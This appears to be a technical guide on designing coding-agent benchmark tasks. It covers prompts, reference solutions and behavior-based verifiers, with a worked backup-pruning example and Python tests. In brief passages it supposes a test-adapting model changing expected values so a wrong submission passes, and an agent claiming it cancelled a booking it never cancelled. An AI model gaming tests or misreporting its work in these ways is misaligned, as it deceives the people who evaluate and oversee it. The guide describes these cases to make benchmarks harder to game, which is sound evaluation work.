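People will disagree about what an engineer should infer from a prompt. One DeepSWE task is to extend scc, a program that counts lines of code, so that users can send output to a file by writing `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The prompt does not specify how to handle a file path that contains a colon. The reference solution handles such paths. Many submissions do not, but they pass anyway because no test covers the case. Yao and colleagues blame the prompt and do not count the omission against the submissions. One could reply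 that a careful engineer would have thought of colons, which are legal in Linux file names. The prompt's author can avoid this disagreement by adding the instruction that Yao and colleagues suggest, to split each entry at its first colon only and treat everything after it as the destination.

### How much to write

SWE-Bench Pro has the longest prompts of the benchmarks discussed here, partly because its raw material often contains very little explanation. One commit message reads only "enable vCard v4.0 contact import", followed by an issue number. Deng and colleagues expanded it into a full report with the expected behavior and steps to reproduce the problem. Most of the added length comes from the requirements and interface sections. One task adds Google Books as a data source to Open Library, an online book catalog, and its prompt has a problem statement, eight requirements and eight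 interface entries.

Some of this is information that no model could guess, such as the exact web address that the program must call. But one of these eight requirements specifies a mechanism rather than behavior, although Deng and colleagues say that the requirements never include specific implementation. It requires the model to use the function `stage_bookworm_metadata` in place of a script's Amazon-only logic.

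When Deng and colleagues removed the two sections and left only the problem statement, GPT-5's solve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests rejecting correct solutions, since models with fewer constraints write more varied solutions and the tests accept only a narrow set. This is plausible, but the sections also specify which files to edit and which functions to write, so they would raise scores even with a perfect verifier. To separate the two effects, engineers would have to check whether the patches that failed without the sections were correct.

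Bercovich argues for brevity because every added word may introduce an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests miss. Bercovich's ideal task fits in two paragraphs, describes the end state instead of the steps, and makes each point once. Bercovich admits to holding this view more strongly than most Terminal-Bench reviewers do, but still expects instructions to be complete enough that "meeting them implies passing the tests".

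Lu and colleagues go further and expect the model to infer what the maintainer wants from the context that a human contributor would have. In the `LOG_WARNING` task, the prompt asks the model to use the new function for every warning in the project but doesn't mention warnings that run over several lines. For these, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error, where the function also writes. The output is the same, but the submission fails because the code would break if somebody later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text. Dan and colleagues' rule cannot settle whether this is fair, since it concerns behavior and the two versions behave identically. The answer depends on whether a competent contributor would have known to chain the lines together.

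Much of the disagreement over prompt length comes from differences between verifiers, because a prompt can specify less when its verifier accepts a wider range of solutions. SWE-Bench Pro uses the projects' own unit tests, which call particular functions, so its prompts have to name those functions. DeepSWE's tests are meant to accept any internal structure, so its prompts can leave the structure out. For some complex tasks, FrontierCode has a language model adapt the tests to the names in a submission.

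### The backup prompt before and after repair

A first draft of the prompt for the backup task might read:

> Add an option `--keep N` to the `backup` command. After writing the new archive, the command deletes all but the N newest archives in the destination folder. The new archive counts as one of the N. Leave every other file in the folder alone.

This looks complete, but it doesn't define "newest" or explain what `--keep 0` should do. The verifier settles both questions. `test_keep_two` expects the command to keep the old archive with the latest date in its name, and `test_keep_zero` expects an error and an unchanged folder. Each solution below fits a reasonable reading of the draft:

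| Solution | `test_keep_two` | `test_keep_zero` |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by the date in the name; rejects 0 before doing anything | Passes | Passes |
| Goes by the time each file last changed; rejects 0 before doing anything | Varies | Passes |
| Goes by the date in the name; 0 deletes every archive | Passes | Fails |
| Goes by the date in the name; 0 means no limit | Passes | Fails |
| Goes by the date in the name; writes the new archive, then reports an error for 0 | Passes | Fails |

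The second solution gets different results from run to run because the test creates the three old archives almost at once and in no fixed order. If each is equally likely to look newest, the solution fails two times out of three. The author could easily mistake this for an unreliable test environment, when the fault is a missing sentence in the prompt.

A solution can implement the "no limit" reading by accident. In Python, `archives[:-0]` is an empty list, so without its check on N, the reference solution would delete nothing when N is 0.

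Small gaps like these multiply. Suppose 60% of otherwise correct solutions go by the date in the name and, independently, half reject 0 before doing anything. Leaving aside lucky passes, only 30% of correct solutions get through (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). The repaired prompt needs just 29 more words, one sentence before the instruction to leave other files alone and one after it:

> The date and time in an archive's name determine its age.
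>
> If N is not a whole number of at least 1, exit with an error and change nothing.

Both additions describe behavior. The prompt still doesn't mention sorting, regular expressions or a function called `prune`, and it omits the text of the error message because no test checks it.

The author could instead have changed the tests. If the test gave each old archive a timestamp that matched its name, a program using either reading of "newest" would pass, and the prompt would not need to specify one. That would be reasonable if the difference did not matter to users, but it does here because copying a backup folder to a new disk can reset the timestamps, and a program that relied on them might then delete the wrong archives.

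Checking the repaired prompt clause by clause also reveals requirements that the tests barely cover. The prompt's last sentence rules out `--keep -1` and `--keep 2.5`, but the verifier tries only 0. The author can add tests for both values and for the missing `accounts.tar.gz` without changing the prompt, because it already states what should happen.

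## Writing the reference solution

After writing the prompt, the author has to solve the task. The solution proves that the task is possible and gives the author something to run the verifier on. In some benchmarks, it also generates the answers that the verifier expects. This use is the riskiest, because any mistake in the solution carries over into the expected answers.

### Proving that the task can be solved

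The reference solution is usually a patch for a repository change and a script for command-line work. Harbor includes an "Oracle agent" that copies the script into the container and runs it in place of a model. The solution is optional in Harbor, but this check requires one.

A passing reference solution proves that at least one submission can satisfy the verifier in the test environment, but not that a model could arrive at one with the information, time and methods the task allows.

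A finished script needs less time than a model that still has to work out what to write. Bercovich's Windows XP task gave agents two hours, and a single installation took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent had time for at most one to three failed attempts. Sometimes even the script needs more resources than the task provides. In the notes for version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), the maintainers report eight tasks whose resource limits kept the reference solution, or a valid solution by a leading model, from consistently finishing.

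The reference may also use a better method than the one the prompt prescribes. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had models build engineering and business software, such as circuit simulators, from written specifications. The verifier accepted numerical results if their error was within a set limit. A passing reference did not show that the prescribed method could meet that limit, so Liu and colleagues also solved every case exactly as the specification instructed and recorded the error. The prescribed methods missed four of the limits, and one case had to be removed.

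### Facts that only the author has

A task author knows which fault they planted and what the tests look for, and can use this knowledge in the solution even if it is not in the prompt or the environment. Bercovich finds that a task may look complete until one reads its solution, and therefore checks the solution for facts that an agent could not have known.

According to Bercovich, a good solution script runs commands that reveal the fault, then applies a fix that follows from their output. A script that goes straight to the fix may depend on information the model has no way to learn.

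The example is a task in which the model has to clean up invoice data containing typos. The reference solution matches entries by Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. This seems fair because the method is general and well known. But the author also chose the typos, and could just as easily have chosen ones that the method misses. Suppose the customer is "Acme Corp" and the solution accepts any name within a distance of 2:

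| Name on the invoice | Distance from "Acme Corp" | Accepted? | Same customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme Corp. | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Acme Crop | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Acme Corporation | 7 | No | Yes |
| Acne Corp | 1 | Yes | No |

If the author plants only the first two variants, the solution gets everything right. But the author chose the limit of 2 because they knew the typos. A model that chose a limit of 1, to avoid merging different companies, would fail without having misread anything. The author could fix this by printing a tax number on every invoice. Both the solution and a model could then group the invoices by that number to find which spellings belong together.

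Exploratory commands suggest that a solution is fair but don't prove it, since an author who already has the answer can add a few searches to the script and ignore their output. A patch contains no exploratory steps. A more reliable check is to trace each choice in the solution to the prompt or the environment. For example, the reference solution to the backup task recognizes archives by the pattern `backup-\d{8}-\d{6}\.tar\.gz`. The prompt doesn't give this pattern, but a model can infer it from the code that names new archives. If the author remembered that an early version of the program named its archives `bk-` plus the date, and made the solution delete those as well, no model could discover the old names unless the repository still mentioned them.

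### Testing the verifier

The reference solution is usually the first submission that the author grades. If it fails, the solution, the verifier or the environment is at fault, but the failure alone doesn't show which. If it passes, the verifier may still be useless, because a verifier that accepts everything would also pass the reference. Authors therefore also submit a no-op and near-misses made by altering the reference.

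The no-op doesn't help when the reference solution itself changes nothing. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) checked the official verifiers of several benchmarks. In τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, they found 24 tasks whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged. On 23 of these, the verifier checked nothing else, so an agent that did nothing received full marks.

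If the reference solution fails, the results of other test submissions are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues had a language model look for faults in the verifiers of another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, then ran submissions designed to expose 70 of the suspected faults. In 31 cases the result was inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks either.

A reference solution can also pass its tests once by luck. One of Bercovich's tasks was to train word2vec, a model that represents words as lists of numbers, so that "queen" minus "woman" plus "man" gives a result close to "king". Over 25 runs, the rank of "king" among the closest words varied from 1 to 40. If Bercovich had looked at one good run and required a rank in the top ten, the test would sometimes have rejected the reference solution. Bercovich recommends deterministic solutions, which give the same result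 every time.

Running only the reference solution repeatedly may not reveal an unreliable verifier. Zhang and colleagues graded submissions to 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times each. The reference patch passed every time, but on two SymPy tasks the verdict on a no-op or a damaged patch changed between runs.

A reference solution that passes every time is still only one way to solve the task. If the same person wrote the tests, a misreading of the prompt is likely to appear in both, and the reference will pass anyway. When an agent fails, Bercovich turns its log into an alternative solution script and steps through it in the container, which can show whether the agent made a mistake or the tests rejected a reasonable solution.

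### When the reference generates the expected answers

The backup task's author worked out by hand which files should remain. Doing this for a simulator or an accounting system may take too long, so authors often run the reference solution and store its output as the expected answer. The reference solution then passes even if it is wrong, because its output is being checked against its own earlier output.

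Suppose the backup author had done this with a solution that deleted old archives before writing the new one. With `--keep 2`, it would keep two old archives and then add the new one, so the stored answer would contain three archives, although the prompt allows only two. The reference would pass and a no-op would fail, as they should, but the verifier would reject every correct submission.

Liu and colleagues found an error of this kind. Industrial controllers run their programs in repeated passes called scans, and one reference implementation applied a delay differently from the worked example in the task's own specification. That implementation had generated the expected answers, so its output matched them despite the error. The error was discovered only when three models produced identical logs that ran one scan ahead of the reference.

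In another case, three models calculated foreign-currency figures that matched each other to the last bit but differed from the reference solution's. The reference solution had applied a scale factor that the specification never defined. This was hidden knowledge again, but this time it affected the expected answers, so a model that followed the specification would lose credit.

Agreement among models is informative because independent mistakes rarely coincide. If three programs are each wrong 20% of the time, and there are ten equally likely wrong answers, all three give the same wrong answer in only 0.008% of cases (0.2³ × 0.1²). Real models are less independent than this because they are trained on much of the same code and may misread a sentence in the same way, so their agreement is a reason to investigate but doesn't settle which answer is correct.

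Liu and colleagues describe a case in which four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference value, but the reference was right. The code that generated the task had repaired a self-intersecting polygon before measuring it, and the grading code had not. The benchmark was wrong to use two definitions of area, but changing the reference value would have made things worse. The more common temptation is to blame the model for a fault in the benchmark. Liu and colleagues logged 28 defects in their verifiers, and had at first blamed the model for all but one of them.

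The remedy is a test whose expected answer someone derives by hand from the specification, without running the reference. A small test can be enough. For the backup task, starting with three old archives and running with `--keep 2` should leave one old archive and the new one, and checking this exposes the error in the order of steps. Expected answers can also come from an outside source. Liu and colleagues compared statistical results with certified values from NIST, the US standards institute, and circuit simulations with the output of ngspice, an established simulator. Such sources are unlikely to repeat the author's mistakes, but their conventions still have to match the specification.

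### Outside checks of DeepSWE's reference solutions

Running every reference solution through its verifier costs little and doesn't require a model. In May 2026, Kim checked all 113 DeepSWE tasks this way in less than an hour on one rented machine.

When all 113 reference solutions failed in the first run, Kim reasoned that the failures must have a shared cause, and suspected the setup before suspecting the benchmark. Kim's machine lacked Docker Compose, a plugin the grading software uses to start its containers, so every task had stopped before reaching the verifier. Kim installed it, added a check that reports when it is missing, and ran everything again. Meridian Labs' *Agents and Solvers*, the documentation for a tool that runs Harbor tasks, also recommends running reference solutions to verify that a set of tasks is configured correctly.

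The four reference solutions that still failed in the corrected run belong to tasks from LangChain, Narwhals, Prometheus and skrub. Kim reran each one alone, which ruled out competition between tasks for the machine's resources. The remaining possible causes were a broken task, a flaky test or environment drift, meaning that something the environment depends on had changed since Datacurve built it. Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software* lists such drift among the defects that benchmarks accumulate after release.

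In June, Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) announced that the company had "fixed dependency drift and removed flaky tests on some tasks". Some of the benchmark's tasks therefore had these problems, but that doesn't establish what went wrong in Kim's four.

Zhang and colleagues reported a second check in November. They excluded seven of the 113 tasks, four because the reference solution did not reach full marks in their environment and three because the solution's verdict changed over three runs. They classed all seven as "staging failures" and attributed them to their own environment rather than to defects in the verifier.

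Both checks found four failing references, but they may not be the same four tasks. The methods also differ, since Kim repeated only the runs that had failed and so missed any flaky task that happened to pass the first time. Running each reference three times catches more flaky tasks, but far from all. A reference that passes 80% of the time still gives the same result in all three runs 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³).

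Neither check separated environment drift from broken tasks, so 4 of 113 is not an estimate of how many tasks were wrong when Datacurve wrote them. Running the reference solution in a preserved copy of the author's original environment would help tell the two apart. If the solution passes there but fails in a newer build, the cause is probably drift. If it fails every time in both environments, the task is probably broken.

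The environment can cause many reference solutions to fail. Zhang and colleagues could not use 33 of 66 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The reference solution failed on 22, its run produced no verdict on 10, and the environment did not build for one. Half the benchmark is unlikely to have been broken at release, since the review process for Terminal-Bench 3.0 already included running each reference solution.

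## Writing a verifier that tests behavior through public interfaces

A verifier has to accept any correct program, including one that divides the work into different functions than the reference solution or words its messages differently. An author can allow for this by running the program only through its public interface, meaning the commands, functions or endpoints it offers to users, and by checking only results specified in the prompt. Tests taken from a pull request often call internal code directly and check details that the prompt doesn't mention.

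### Why a project's own tests reject correct code

In pylint-4551, the SWE-bench Verified task about type hints, the diagrams come from a tool called pyreverse that ships with pylint. One of the hidden test files imports `get_annotation`, the function that the prompt never mentions, together with two others:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

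Without that function, Python stops at this line and runs none of the tests in the file, however good the submission's diagrams are.

A SWE-Bench Pro task from the security scanner vuls has the same fault in Go. Its tests call `parseRpmQfLine`, a helper that the original pull request refactored. The helper reads a line of output from `rpm -qf`, the Linux command that reports which package a file belongs to. The technology news site VentureBeat describes an agent that solved the task correctly by writing the same logic inline, but failed because the tests referred to a function that existed only in the original author's version. Go names that begin with a lower-case letter are private to their package, so no outside program can call `parseRpmQfLine`. The tests can call it only because Go lets test files belong to the package they test. If the function is missing, the package's tests do not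 compile, and none of them run.

OpenAI points out that contributors write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. Testing a small helper directly is reasonable in that setting, because the test finds bugs quickly and a developer who renames the helper can update the test in the same commit. A model can't make that update because the test is hidden from it.

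Tests that enforce implementation details are common. OpenAI found them in 35.5% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, even though developers had already screened all 500 tasks in the benchmark for this problem. The share across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model often failed. OpenAI reports that in the earlier screening, 61.1% of candidate tasks were flagged by at least one of three reviewers for tests that might reject valid solutions.

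### Calling what users call

The public interface depends on the program. For a command-line tool, it is the command and its options, the files it reads and writes, and its exit code. For a library, it is the functions that users import, and for a web service, it is the addresses that other programs call. Naming conventions are only a partial guide. Python programmers mark private functions with a leading underscore. `get_annotation` has no underscore, but it isn't part of the public interface, because someone who wants a diagram runs `pyreverse` and never calls that function.

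A fair test for the pylint task would run `pyreverse` on the short class in the issue, whose constructor takes `a: str = None`, and check that the diagram shows a type next to `a`. The expected output in the issue is "something like" `a : String`, so the test should also accept `str` and `Optional[str]`.

Bercovich, in *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, also warns against brittle checks on source code. A test for the backup task could search the submission for `unlink`, the call the reference solution uses to delete files. This test would reject a program that calls `os.remove`, which does the same thing, and accept one that only mentions `unlink` in a comment.

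Tests of internal functions can accept wrong code too. Suppose the author of the backup task had written this test:

```python
from backup import prune

def test_prune(tmp_path):
    for day in ("01", "02", "03"):
        (tmp_path / f"backup-202001{day}-120000.tar.gz").touch()
    prune(tmp_path, 2)
    assert len(list(tmp_path.iterdir())) == 2
```

The alternative is to run `backup --keep 2` and inspect the remaining files. The two tests disagree about every one of these submissions:

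| Submission | Test that imports `prune` | Test that runs the command |
|---|---|---|
| Correct; deletes the files in the main function | Fails | Passes |
| Correct; calls its helper `remove_old` | Fails | Passes |
| Correct; its `prune` takes a list of files, not a folder | Fails | Passes |
| Wrong; accepts `--keep` but never calls `prune` | Passes | Fails |
| Wrong; calls `prune` before writing the new archive | Passes | Fails |

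In the last two submissions, the helper works but the command doesn't. A user of the first would still see old archives pile up, and a user of the second would always have one archive too many.

### Building the backup verifier

Test authors who read the reference solution first tend to test what that solution does. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), test authors instead work from a behavioral specification that lists the inputs, expected outcomes, behavior to preserve and public points at which a test can observe the program. Other people write the reference solutions in separate workspaces, so the test authors cannot simply copy what those solutions do.

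For the backup task, such a specification fits in a small table:

| Promise | What the test runs | What a user would see |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the N newest archives, including the new one | `--keep` with 1, 2, 4 and 9, starting from three old archives | The right old archives and one new one |
| Go by the date in the name | The same runs, with misleading file timestamps | The same files |
| Leave other files alone | The same runs, with two unrelated files in the folder | Both files, with their contents unchanged |
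| Reject an invalid N and change nothing | `--keep` with 0, -1, 2.5 and "two" | An error and an unchanged folder |
| Preserve existing behavior | The command without `--keep` | All the old files and a usable new archive |

The first step is a function that prepares a folder, runs the command and records what is left. It replaces the simpler `run_backup` from the first version of the verifier. (The import lines are omitted here.)

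```python
FIRST = "backup-20200101-120000.tar.gz"
SECOND = "backup-20200102-120000.tar.gz"
THIRD = "backup-20200103-120000.tar.gz"
OLD = {FIRST: b"1", SECOND: b"2", THIRD: b"3"}
OTHER = {"notes.txt": b"notes", "accounts.tar.gz": b"accounts"}

def run_backup(tmp_path, *options):
    src, dest = tmp_path / "src", tmp_path / "dest"
    src.mkdir()
    dest.mkdir()
    (src / "report.txt").write_text("March figures")
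    for name, data in (OLD | OTHER).items():
        (dest / name).write_bytes(data)
    for days, name in enumerate([FIRST, SECOND, THIRD]):
        t = 1_600_000_000 - days * 86_400    # FIRST looks newest
        os.utime(dest / name, (t, t))
    result = subprocess.run(["backup", *options, src, dest])
    after = {p.name: p.read_bytes()
             for p in dest.iterdir() if p.is_file()}
    return result.returncode, after

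def new_archives(after):
    return [name for name in after
            if fnmatch(name, "backup-*.tar.gz") and name not in OLD]
```

The files' modification times run in the opposite order to the dates in their names. A submission that uses modification times to determine age will now keep the wrong archive on every run with `--keep 2`, but it sometimes passed the first version of the verifier by luck. This test is fair only because the repaired prompt says that the name determines the age. The folder also contains `accounts.tar.gz`, which a carelessly written submission would treat as a backup.

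Next come the fail-to-pass tests for the new option:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("n, kept", [
    ("1", set()),
    ("2", {THIRD}),
    ("4", {FIRST, SECOND, THIRD}),
    ("9", {FIRST, SECOND, THIRD}),
])
def test_keep(tmp_path, n, kept):
    code, after = run_backup(tmp_path, "--keep", n)
    assert code == 0
    assert after.keys() & OLD.keys() == kept
    assert len(new_archives(after)) == 1
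    assert OTHER.items() <= after.items()
```

The author worked out the expected files by hand from the prompt, so a mistake in the reference solution can't carry over into them. The test checks the folder and ignores anything the program prints about its own work. Zhang and colleagues also prioritize the final state when they instruct a language model to write verifiers, because an agent can write that it canceled a booking without canceling it.

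The test counts new archives, not new files. If a submission also wrote a small log file to the folder, it would pass, since the prompt limits only the number of archives. The rule for an invalid N is stricter, so its test compares the whole folder:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("n", ["0", "-1", "2.5", "two"])
def test_invalid_keep(tmp_path, n):
    code, after = run_backup(tmp_path, "--keep", n)
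    assert code != 0
    assert after == OLD | OTHER
```

The last step is a regression test:

```python
def test_without_keep(tmp_path):
    code, after = run_backup(tmp_path)
    assert code == 0
    assert (OLD | OTHER).items() <= after.items()
    [new] = new_archives(after)
    with tarfile.open(fileobj=io.BytesIO(after[new])) as tar:
        assert any(name.endswith("report.txt")
                   for name in tar.getnames())
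```

The test needs to open the archive because a submission could break the backup and still leave a file with the right name. It doesn't check which folder inside the archive holds `report.txt`. An author who knows that users' restore scripts depend on the full path could check that too, since the prompt gives no reason to change the path.

The author should also run the project's existing tests, after checking for any that call internal functions. Tests that do are less unfair than hidden tests of a new helper, because the model can read them in the repository and see which names they use. But they can still reject a sensible solution that reorganizes the code they call. If a sensible solution would do that, the author should replace them with tests of the command.

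Some behavior is hard to test from outside the program. In the more difficult version of the task, an archive left incomplete by a crash must not count as one of the N. The author could limit the size of the files the program may write, so that the first run fails partway through an archive, and then check that a second run keeps the right ones. This test gives the same result every time, but a submission that deletes the partial file after a write error would pass, even though a power cut would still leave a broken archive behind. Killing the program partway through is closer to a real crash, but the result then depends on timing, so the test may become flaky.

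### Visible behavior that the prompt does not promise

A test that runs the program from outside can still be unfair if it checks visible details that the prompt does not specify, such as the exact wording of a message, the order of lines in a log or the number in an exit code.

In scikit-learn-14520, a task from the original SWE-bench, the issue reports that a method of `TfidfVectorizer`, a tool for turning text into numbers, accepts a `copy` argument but ignores it. The project's developers decided to phase the argument out, and the hidden test requires a deprecation warning that begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22". OpenAI notes that the developers chose this wording in a discussion that the model can't access.

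The usual remedy is to check the type of an error or warning, not its text. Zhang and colleagues use this as their example for one of the rules they give their verifier-writing model, which is to make each check as loose as possible while still telling correct submissions from wrong ones. In Python, `pytest.raises(ValueError)` accepts any message, as well as any error that the programmer has defined as a kind of `ValueError`. But `pytest.raises(Exception)` is too loose for most purposes, because it would also accept a crash from a misspelled variable name.

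Checking only the warning's type would not fix the scikit-learn test, because a reasonable engineer could respond to the issue by making `copy` work, which would produce no warning. The prompt would have to say that the project wants to phase out the argument.

The backup verifier checks only that the exit code isn't zero. A submission that doesn't handle `--keep two` and crashes with a long Python traceback before changing anything will pass. By the letter of the prompt it should, since it exits with an error and changes nothing. An author who wants a helpful message can require in the prompt that it mention `--keep`, then test for that word in the error output without prescribing the rest of the message.

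*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) describes a system that recovers a written specification from a coding session, has a second agent rebuild the program from it, and checks the result partly with yes-or-no questions. A question is acceptable only if every correct implementation of the request would get a "yes". A task author can apply the same rule to each assertion in a verifier by trying to think of a correct program that would fail it. For example, if `backup` happened to print `Deleted backup-20200101-120000.tar.gz`, a test for that line would break the rule, because a program that deleted the file silently would also be correct.

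A test can fairly check for exact text when the prompt specifies it. In the FrontierCode task about `LOG_WARNING`, the prompt requires warnings to go to standard error, appear with or without the `--verbose` option, and start with `warning:`, so a test can check all three. A fixed prefix is also useful because other programs may search the output for it.

The same distinction applies when an author compares a submission's behavior with the reference solution's. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) concludes that someone still has to judge any difference against the stated requirements, which can take a lot of work. Yao and colleagues cite PatchDiff, a tool that looks for inputs on which a submission and the gold patch behave differently. Its developers reviewed some of the differing patches and could show that only 28.6% were wrong. They could not judge most of the patches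 either way. A test that treated every difference as an error would therefore reject an unknown number of correct submissions.

### Tasks with many correct outputs

Correct programs sometimes produce different results as well as different messages. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, but `0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1` gives 0.6. If two programs differ only in the order they add these numbers, a test for exact equality would reject one of them. The test should accept any value within a small tolerance of the expected result.

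The tolerance has to accept results from every reasonable method and reject likely mistakes. This is easier when the test input makes those mistakes produce large errors. Suppose a task asks for the variance of a list of numbers, and a common mistake is to divide by n − 1 where the prompt says n. With 1,000 numbers, the wrong answer is only 0.1% too high, so a tolerance of 1% would accept it. With five numbers, it is 25% too high, so even a much wider tolerance would reject it.

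When results depend on chance, the author also has to consider how many of them the verifier checks. If a correct program passes each of ten independent checks 95% of the time, it passes all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Fixing the random seed doesn't always help, because two correct programs may draw their random numbers in different orders. The author can average over more runs or widen the limits.

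Computing the comparison in code is also safer than leaving it to a language model. Zhang and colleagues note that a model's verdict reflects the model's biases.

Other outputs differ only in form. Two JSON files may list the same fields in a different order, so a test should parse them before comparing them. Some problems also have many right answers. If a program has to list software packages in the order they should be installed, several orders may work. The verifier can check that every package appears once and comes after the packages it depends on, but it shouldn't compare the list with the reference solution's.

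An end-to-end test, which takes the program through a complete task, leaves even more design choices open. Suppose the program must let users save a drawing and open it again later, and the prompt doesn't specify a file format. A test can save a drawing, restart the program, open the file and compare the two drawings without looking inside the file. If the program must also open files from older versions, the author has to include an old file in the test, because saving and reloading with the same version doesn't test whether old files still work.

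End-to-end tests tend to be slower than tests of single functions, and their failures are harder to diagnose. If an early step fails, the test may not show whether later steps work. A few short scenarios, each starting from a fresh state, are usually easier to interpret than one long scenario.

### Adapting the tests to the submission

A task author may want to test functions directly without specifying their names in the prompt. FrontierCode does this with mutagent, a tool that uses a language model to edit either the tests or the application code to match the other. The benchmark then runs the tests as usual. Lu and colleagues use mutagent for complex tasks, where a fixed test might reject a good solution because of a function name or the wording of an error.

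If a hidden test calls `prune(folder, 2)` and a submission has a function called `remove_old(2, folder)`, the model can change only the call in the test. But its edits could also let a wrong submission pass. If a submission leaves three archives when it should leave two, the model could change the expected number to three. If a submission has a working `prune` that the command never calls, the model could add the missing call to the application code, which would finish the task for the submission.

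Paltenghi and Chandra limit their own test adapter much more tightly. It may change imports, the names of modules, functions and classes, and function signatures, but not assertions, expected values, any other check on behavior, or the implementation. It also has a maximum number of attempts and must list every adaptation in its report.

Even under these rules, a test of a helper can miss a bug in the code that calls it. Suppose two submissions list the old archives, write the new one, and then call the same helper to delete all but a given number of the old ones. The correct submission has the helper keep N − 1, to make room for the new archive, while the wrong one has it keep N. Because the helpers are identical, no test of the helper alone can tell the submissions apart, however carefully a model adapts it, but a test that runs the command can.

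Adapting the test also makes submissions harder to compare, because each may face a slightly different version. An author who uses this method should save each adapted version and use a script to check that the assertions have not changed. It would also help to break the submission deliberately, for example by disabling the deletion, and confirm that the adapted test then fails.

There is little public evidence on how often mutagent makes such mistakes. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode produces 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere in the same article they give 81% as the reduction in false positives compared with SWE-Bench Pro. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adapting the tests. FrontierCode treats correctness checks as blockers, so one bad adaptation can decide whether a submission passes, while in AfterVibe the adapted tests contribute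 at most half of the score.

### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE

Datacurve compared SWE-Bench Pro's verifiers, which come from the projects' own tests, with the verifiers it wrote for DeepSWE to check observable behavior. VentureBeat reports that the company drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran 10 model configurations three times on each task, for a total of 900 rollouts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the task.

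| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says correct, verifier fails it | 24% | 1.1% |
| Judge says wrong, verifier passes it | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| All disagreements | 32% | 1.4% |

Datacurve gives slightly different figures for SWE-Bench Pro in its own summary, 25% and 8%.

For each benchmark, the first two figures appear to be shares of all rollouts, because they add up to the third, allowing for rounding. They would not if one were a share of the correct submissions and the other a share of the wrong ones. VentureBeat's wording, that SWE-Bench Pro's verifiers rejected correct implementations "24% of the time", makes that figure sound like a share of the correct submissions. If the figures are shares of all rollouts, the error rates as defined in the first section are higher.

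How much higher depends on how many rollouts passed. If half did, 41.5% of all rollouts passed and were correct (50 − 8.5), and another 24% were correct but failed, so 65.5% were correct in total. The verifiers would then have rejected 37% of correct submissions (24/65.5) and accepted 25% of wrong ones (8.5/34.5). On the same assumption, DeepSWE's verifiers would have rejected about 2% of correct submissions and accepted 0.6% of wrong ones.

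If error rates of 37% and 25% apply equally to two models, the difference between their scores is only about 38% of the true difference. A true gap of 20 points would show up as less than 8. This may partly explain why leading models score so close together on SWE-Bench Pro.

The sample is effectively smaller than 900 rollouts, because a bad test affects every rollout on its task. In the extreme case where each task's tests either reject everything or make no mistakes, there are only 30 independent observations, and a figure of 24% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Even that margin would not explain the difference from DeepSWE's 1.1%.

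The judge can also be wrong. If it too often judged broken patches to be correct, it would overstate false rejections, though we would then expect more of them on DeepSWE too. Datacurve has an interest in the result because it wrote one of the two benchmarks and sells its services in the same market, but it published the tasks, rollouts and grading software, so others can repeat the comparison. OpenAI independently found that overly strict tests were one of the main faults in SWE-Bench Pro, which supports the general finding but not the exact figure.

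The audit also does not show that public-interface testing alone caused the difference, since Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's prompts and tests together, while SWE-Bench Pro's new prompts had to fit old tests.

The low rate of false acceptances on DeepSWE is the most doubtful result. A judge and a verifier can agree and both be wrong, because both can fail to detect the same missing feature. Yao and colleagues wrote new tests for each passing submission and concluded that 43.5% of DeepSWE's passes violated the prompt. That is about 20% of all the rollouts they considered, compared with Datacurve's 0.3%. Their study examined only submissions that had passed, so it doesn't contradict the low rate of false rejections.

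## Verifiers written by language models

People can write the verifiers for a benchmark of 100 tasks. Training a coding model takes far more tasks, and Zhang and colleagues note that most tasks collected from real use come without a verifier. The obvious remedy is to have a language model write the missing verifiers, but its mistakes may do more harm in training than in a benchmark. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, warn that a faulty verifier can keep rewarding the same violation or keep discarding the same valid solution.

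### Why they are hard to write

A model that writes a verifier has to anticipate every correct solution, as well as incorrect ones, while a model that solves the task has to find only one correct solution. Zhang and colleagues describe three further difficulties.

The verifier runs after the model writes it, and it uses different evidence from the model. Suppose the task were to tidy a backup folder by hand instead of changing the `backup` program. The verifier could inspect only the files that remain. To check whether the agent deleted the right files, it needs the original file list, so the model has to save that list in the verifier.

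Some requirements are also missing from the prompt. For example, a company policy that isn't in the prompt may require an agent to ask the customer to confirm a refund before processing it. Finally, no submissions exist yet when a model writes a verifier, so the model can test it only on solutions it makes up itself.

### The Veritas experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a better scaffold could overcome these difficulties. The model received the prompt and starting environment, but not the reference solution, official tests or submissions. For SWE-bench Verified, it read a bug report and the unfixed repository, then wrote a Python test file that should fail on that code and pass after any correct fix. It could not run anything while writing. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, it wrote a shell script that inspects the files an agent leaves behind.

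Their scaffold, Veritas, adds three things to an existing one called OpenCode:

- An evidence header lists what the verifier will be able to see. If this evidence cannot show whether a submission meets a requirement, the model must leave that requirement unchecked.
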